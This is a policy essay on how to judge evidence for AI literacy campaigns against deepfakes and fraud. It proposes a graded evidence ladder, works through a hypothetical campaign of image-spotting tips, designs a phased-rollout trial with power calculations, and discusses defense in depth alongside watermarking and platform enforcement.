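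There is also some evidence on behavior. In small experimental groups, about a quarter of adults aged 55 and over often used the techniques in their own browsing, and records of the sites they visited showed that they were reading better sources. Browsing records are a much better outcome measure than a quiz. But this evidence seems to come from the small groups, not the millions who saw the advertisements, and Stanford Impact Labs does not say how many people used the techniques without watching the videos.

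Stanford Social Media Lab's earlier evidence was weaker than its publicity suggests. The lab tells visitors to *Digital Strength* that digital literacy "is proven to work", citing a study of a one-hour online course for older adults, *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*. The 143 people who took the course went from 64% to 85% accuracy at telling true news from false, while 238 people in a comparison group went from 55% to 57%. The course takers started nine points ahead, so the two groups were not alike to begin with. Ryan Moore, who led the work, called the study preliminary and planned to follow it with "a proper randomized experiment", according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Ryan Moore*. *Can digital literacy improve older adults’ resilience to misinformation?* (Moore, Tran and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for an experiment with 1,600 people.

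The Stanford team at least looked for an effect, which many campaigns do not do. EXCITE's *Learn What to Trust* (2026) describes an online campaign about health misinformation for rural Americans aged 55 and over on low incomes. The campaign aimed to get people to engage with the material, increase the time they spent on it, and learn which advertisements appealed to them. These aims are sensible for choosing between advertisements, but meeting them, like meeting Canada's enrollment targets, does not show whether anyone has become harder to mislead.

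Organizations report reach because advertising platforms provide the number for free and it is always large. Reach grows with the budget whether or not the program works. The Stanford videos would have reached 10 million people even if they had improved nobody's skills.

Researchers can measure behavior at this scale. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* describes an experiment on Facebook with 33 million users, some of whom saw ads reminding them to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder cut the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6%. That is a tiny effect over a very short time, but the researchers could detect it and roughly estimate its size.

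A literacy campaign could do the same by withholding its advertisements from a random 5% of its audience. In an audience of 10 million, that would leave 500,000 people for comparison. The advertising platform would have no record of which people later lost money to fraud, but a bank that ran the campaign among its own customers would.

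## A graded standard of evidence and a worked judgment

A program can have good evidence on one point and none on another. For example, an experiment may show that a set of tips works, while nobody knows whether people who scroll past the tips in an advertisement learn anything. A single pass mark would hide that difference, so officials need a graded standard. Other fields already have such standards, and much of what they require would suit AI literacy programs.

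### What existing standards require

The most demanding standards come from researchers who study how to prevent problems such as drug use and child abuse. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015) sets requirements for three stages of research, and each stage includes the requirements of the one before. The Society for Prevention Research endorsed these requirements.

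An intervention has efficacy if it works under good conditions, usually with its developers in charge. To show this, researchers need a control group, preferably formed by random assignment, and they must include everyone they assigned in the analysis. They must report every outcome they measured, record how much of the lesson people received, and find no serious harm. They also need a follow-up, and six months is a reasonable minimum. One trial is enough only if its result would be very unlikely by chance alone (a p-value of about .005, rather than the usual .05). Otherwise, they must repeat the trial with the same lesson and similar people.

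Effectiveness means that the intervention also works under ordinary conditions, when teachers rather than research staff deliver it. Researchers must report results for each important group of people and show that the effect is large enough to matter. They must also give convincing evidence that the developers' involvement has not biased the results. Gottfredson and colleagues cite a review of psychology studies in which 92% of findings held up when the original team repeated the work, compared with 65% when an independent team did. Developers may also get better results because they deliver their own programs better. Under these standards, an independent trial is desirable but not required, because so few programs have had one.

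Only effective interventions should go on to the last stage, scale-up. By then, the organizations that deliver them need training, coaching and a way to monitor quality. Researchers should keep measuring outcomes at this stage, because well-established effects often shrink. In one review of influential medical studies, later research found contradictory results or much smaller effects for about a third of the original findings.

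Gottfredson and colleagues also require a claim of efficacy to name the intervention, outcome, population, time and setting, so "this course works" would not be acceptable. They set high standards to push research forward, and they warn that it would be premature to require programs already in use to meet all of them. Researchers still use the standards. *The first 1001 days*, a review of parenting programs, judged its studies against them stage by stage.

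American education law requires less evidence. It recognizes four tiers, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *What Is an Evidence-Based Practice?*. Strong evidence requires at least one good experiment that found a statistically significant benefit. Moderate evidence requires a good study with a nonrandom comparison group, and promising evidence requires a correlational study with statistical controls. A program with none of these can still qualify if research suggests it is likely to work and someone is examining its effects.

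The law sets no minimum effect and no follow-up period. For strong evidence, the regulations also require a large sample from several sites, but "large" can mean as few as 350 people. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, which is five times the average in large education trials.

The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal website that reviews studies of school programs, is stricter about how researchers run a study. Its top rating goes to well-run randomized trials that lose few participants and to studies that compare people on either side of a cutoff for receiving a program, according to REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with ESSA*. But Education Week (2024) reports that the National Institute for Direct Instruction criticized the clearinghouse in 2017 for rating programs without considering whether schools had fully implemented them.

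The clearinghouse is still running, but its future is uncertain. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) reports that the institute behind it lost 161 employees in the first two months of the second Trump administration. The clearinghouse still completed 271 new study reviews between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026). That month, a strategy report from the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) recommended that the clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies and programs and concentrate on practical guides for teachers. The Education Department did not commit to the recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). The clearinghouse's *Handbooks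 & Reviewer Resources* page lists a 2022 rulebook as current, and the U.S. Department of Education's regulations still contained the evidence tiers in June 2026.

In England, the Education Endowment Foundation reports a program's effect as months of extra progress and separately rates how far readers can trust the finding, on a scale of up to five padlocks. Five padlocks require a randomized trial that could detect an effect size of 0.2 and that lost no more than a tenth of its participants. A trial that finds no effect can also earn five, so readers can distinguish a program that showed no effect in a strong trial from one that was never tested.

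### A ladder for AI literacy

The scale below combines these standards with the evidence on AI literacy. No official body has adopted it. A program at any level must also meet the requirements of the levels to its left.

| | Plausible | Works in a controlled test | Works in the field | Works at scale | Counts as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A named harm, and the steps by which the lesson could prevent it | People judge new material better and still trust what is genuine | People act more safely when they don't know it is a test | The same behavior, averaged over everyone offered the program | Fewer victims or smaller losses, by enough to justify the cost |
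| Comparison | None yet, but a trial in preparation | Random assignment of people | Random assignment in the kind of place that will run the program | Random assignment of areas or starting dates | Random assignment, with enough people to detect the smallest worthwhile effect |
| Follow-up | None | Two weeks | Six months | Six months, then yearly tests on new fakes or scams | As long as officials say the protection lasts |
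| Variation tested | None | Many items, made with several current generators or scam methods | The people most at risk, named in advance | The main regions and language groups | Methods that deceivers adopt in response |
| Delivery record | The full lesson in writing | Who finished it | What ordinary staff delivered, and to whom | Checks at random sites, against a threshold set in advance | The same checks, plus full costs |
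| Evaluators | Anyone | The developers, with a preregistered plan | An independent team | An independent team | An independent team with access to records of the harm |

The controlled test is easier to pass than the Society for Prevention Research's efficacy stage because a two-week follow-up is enough, so developers can describe an early result honestly without waiting half a year. The ladder is stricter about independence, which is required from the field stage onward because the developers of a literacy lesson often also write the test.

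Keeping a delivery record may itself improve a program. Gottfredson and colleagues cite research in which programs that monitored delivery had effects two to three times as large as those of programs that did not, although well-run organizations may also be more likely to monitor.

Evidence can come out of order. The trial of an audio game in Uganda measured money lost to fraud, a top-rung outcome, before anyone independent had tested the game. An official could report that result but should add that the people who ran the trial also wrote the account of it.

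Each rung allows a different public statement. The examples below are invented, and the last three assume trials that nobody has yet run.

| Rung | What an official may truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Plausible | "These tips might help people recognize fake images. We are testing whether they do." |
| Works in a controlled test | "In an experiment, adults who studied these tips were better at telling fake images from real ones two weeks later." |
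| Works in the field | "Six months after our library course, people over 65 were more likely to call back and check a suspicious request for money." |
| Works at scale | "People in areas with the program check suspicious requests more often than people in areas still waiting for it." |
| Counts as a safety measure | "The program cut fraud losses by about a fifth over the following year, and it saved more than it cost." |

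Only the last of these supports the word "protects".

### Judging a campaign of illustrated tips

Suppose a government plans to spend $5 million showing ten million adults illustrated tips for spotting AI-made images. Each online advertisement will carry one tip and link to the full set. The draft press release calls the campaign "a proven defense against deepfakes". The evidence for this claim is the pair of experiments by Geissler and colleagues, in which illustrated tips did better than four other short lessons.

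On outcome, the tips come close to passing the controlled test. People who saw them became better at telling AI images from real ones in both experiments, but neither experiment could rule out that trust in real images fell by more than five percentage points, the limit the researchers had set. The campaign also has not said which harm it means to prevent. If that harm is the spread of political fakes, the tips should make people share fewer of them, which they did in only one experiment.

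The comparison is sound. The two-week follow-up is just long enough for the controlled test but far too short for the field, especially since part of the gain had already disappeared by then.

Variation is a bigger problem, because most of the example images came from a generator released in 2023 and everyone in the experiments was an American adult who answers online surveys. The government would show the tips to people who rarely take surveys, to warn them about generators that make fewer visible mistakes.

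No campaign like this has a delivery record. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, saw all the tips, and then took a test, which may itself have helped them remember. Someone who sees a single tip before a video gets a much smaller dose.

The people who designed the tips also evaluated them, which is acceptable for a controlled test because they preregistered the second experiment. No independent researchers have repeated it.

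So the tips nearly qualify as "works in a controlled test", at least for older fakes. The campaign is only plausible, because nobody has tested the tips as advertisements. The press release should replace "proven defense" with something like "In American experiments, people who studied these tips got better at spotting AI-made images. We are now finding out whether our campaign has the same effect."

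Instead of cancelling the campaign, the government could repeat the controlled test before it buys any advertising, using images from current generators and about 500 people in each group. The test would take a few weeks and would show whether the tips still help and whether they damage trust in real images. If the tips no longer help, the government can rewrite them.

### The missing study

If the tips pass, the government should find out how the campaign affects the public. It can do this with a phased rollout, dividing the country into areas and drawing lots to decide the order in which they get the campaign. The areas still waiting serve as the control group, and every area eventually gets the campaign.

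| | January | February | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the areas | Campaign starts | Survey | Survey | Campaign continues |
| Second half | No campaign | Survey | Survey | Campaign starts |

Gottfredson and colleagues point out that this design cannot show lasting effects, because the control group eventually gets the program too. The second half therefore has to wait until after the July survey. If it started in March, the government would learn about the first two months but not the sixth.

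Many governments already introduce programs in stages but choose the order for convenience. Canada's initiative, for example, started with students and teachers, and comparing them with the general public would provide little evidence about the course. Drawing lots to set the order among the community organizations that offer the general course would cost almost nothing.

An independent survey team would interview different people in February and July, because people could learn from taking the first survey. It would introduce the survey as one about local news. Each person would see 30 images and clips: 20 real ones, five older fakes and five fakes from generators released since the government wrote the tips. For each item, the team would ask whether the person would share it, and record whether they opened a link to the original source before answering. The team would wait until the end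 to tell people that some items were fake and ask them to pick those out. It would then tell them which ones were fake.

The number of areas depends on how many people take in the tips. Suppose half of the adults in an area do, and that the tips still improve their judgment by 0.20 standard deviations after six months, which is optimistic. The average effect on everyone would be 0.10, and a trial that assigned individuals would need 1,600 people per group. This trial assigns whole areas. If the team interviews 20 people in each area, and 2% of the variation in scores lies between areas, the requirement grows by a factor of 1.38:

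1,600 × 1.38 ≈ 2,200 people per group, or 110 areas

If only a fifth of adults take in the tips, the average effect falls to 0.04 and the trial needs more than six times as many people. The government would then do better to improve the advertisements before testing them. An estimate of zero from the smaller trial would still be useful because, with a margin of error of about 0.07, it would rule out an average benefit larger than that.

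Before January, the government should publish what result would persuade it to continue the campaign. It might require better judgment of the newest fakes in July and a confidence interval that excludes a five-point loss of trust in real images. People in areas still waiting for the campaign can see its advertisements, which would make it look less effective than it is, so the survey should ask people in both groups whether they saw them.

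If ministers insist on starting everywhere at once, the government could still use weaker designs. It could compare monthly fraud reports with those of a similar country that has no campaign, at several points before and after the campaign starts. Gottfredson and colleagues found that such comparisons can give results close to those of randomized trials. They also accept designs based on a cutoff. For example, a bank that offers coaching only to customers above a certain risk score could compare customers just above that score with those just below it.

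### Objections to demanding trials

Some people will object that deception changes faster than researchers can test defenses against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Formal reviews of evidence are slow. The most comprehensive ones at the What Works Clearinghouse can take up to three years, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' strategy report.

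Trials of short lessons do not have to take that long. The controlled test takes weeks, and in the phased rollout half the country gets the tips immediately. Reviews could also be faster. FAS's *Getting 'What Works' in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* describes options for "living" reviews, which reviewers update as new studies appear. If an election is three weeks away, officials may reasonably use a lesson that is only plausible, as long as they say so and withhold it from a random few percent of the audience for comparison. The objection is strongest against trials of tips about particular flaws, because a new generator can make the result obsolete. It hardly applies to a rule such as calling back on a known number, so a funder worried about speed should test such rules first.

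Another objection is that the lessons cost too little to be worth testing. Gottfredson and colleagues report that some prevention researchers take a similar view of their own field, believing that little harm comes from spreading a program that later turns out to be weaker than it looked. Those researchers have a point if the lesson is harmless, but costs are easy to undercount. Gottfredson and colleagues would include staff training, premises and the value of volunteers' time, and *Standards of Evidence for Conducting and Reporting Economic Evaluations in Prevention Science* (Crowley, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) offers separate standards for such calculations.

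A cheap lesson can still do harm. After the Croatian workshops, most students called a real photo fake. A cheap program can rely on weaker evidence of benefit than an expensive one, but it needs equally strong evidence that it does no harm. The test is also cheap. If each interview costs $20, the roughly 8,800 interviews in the phased rollout would cost $176,000, or about 3.5% of the campaign's budget.

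An AI literacy course that helps people use AI at work or follow a public debate may deserve funding even if it stops no fraud. The ladder does not apply to those aims. Problems arise when a government pays for a general course out of a safety budget, or cites it as a reason not to fund something else. Organizers can avoid this by stating which aim each part of the course serves and asking for safety evidence only for the parts they claim improve safety.

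Many other safety measures have little evidence behind them, which is a good reason to hold them to the same standard. Labels on AI-written messages, for example, have mostly failed to make the messages less persuasive. Some measures would be easier to test than a lesson. A bank could delay large transfers to new recipients for a randomly chosen half of its customers, then use its own records to compare the two halves' losses. A funder choosing between two untested measures can pay for a small trial of each.

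The ladder limits what officials may claim but leaves them free to warn people. A police force that learns of a new scam should tell the public the same day, but it should not say the following week that its warning has prevented fraud unless it has checked.

### Keeping developers and platforms responsible

Literacy programs could also do harm by shifting responsibility onto the public. If a government tells people to protect themselves, developers may feel less pressure to stop their tools from cloning voices, and a bank may blame a customer who falls for a scam after taking its course.

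Experiments on climate policy give this worry some support. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that offering people a nudge toward green energy reduced their support for a carbon tax. They suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of an easy solution. Support recovered when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. AI policy may not work the same way, but the result is a reason to be frank about how much a literacy program can do.

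Developers could prevent a lot of harm themselves. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out the research priorities agreed in Singapore, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They argue that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable if they don't. They describe the science on sexual images made without consent as comparatively mature, but common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are still missing.

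Governments can design programs to guard against the shift in responsibility. For example, they could bar banks from refusing a refund because the customer had completed a fraud course, and they could keep separate budgets for enforcement and lessons.

### When a partly effective layer helps

A lesson may be worth having alongside other defenses even if the people who take it still miss most fakes. Safety researchers call this approach defense in depth, where each layer stops some of what the others let through. Other layers include provenance marking, in which a generator attaches a watermark or a record of origin to everything it makes, and enforcement by platforms, which remove fakes or close the accounts that post them.

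The number of fakes that deceive people depends on how much the layers overlap:

share that deceives = share the other layers miss × share of those that people also miss

Suppose marking and enforcement together stop 80 of every 100 fakes, and trained people would recognize 30 of the 100 if they saw them all.

| Which fakes trained people recognize | Fakes that still deceive people |
|---|---|
| Only fakes that the other layers have already stopped | 20 |
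| The same share of stopped and missed fakes | 14 |
| All 20 that the other layers missed, and 10 others | 0 |

People recognize 30% of fakes in every row, yet the lesson's contribution ranges from nothing to complete protection. It depends on whether people recognize the fakes that the other layers miss.

Tips about visible flaws may be near the first row. They work best on crude fakes, which automated filters may also catch easily. A careful fraudster can defeat all three layers by using an excellent generator that leaves no mark and sending the video in a private message that no platform checks. Marking has gaps even in public posts, because the main barriers are standardization and adoption, as the Singapore priorities note.

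The call-back rule doesn't need a watermark or a platform's help, so it still works on a private phone line. It fails when people panic or forget, but a bank can guard against some of those failures by delaying the transfer.

Evaluators can measure this added protection by testing trained and untrained people on unmarked fakes that a platform's filters have missed. Vendors who test with an ordinary collection of fakes will include many that would never have reached the public, so they may overstate what the lesson adds.

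False alarms also add up across layers. If a platform wrongly flags 2% of real images and people reject 17% of the rest, nearly 19% of real images end up flagged or rejected. Layers can undermine each other, because people used to seeing marks on AI images may assume an unmarked image is real. A lesson taught alongside provenance marking should therefore explain that a missing mark doesn't prove an image is real.
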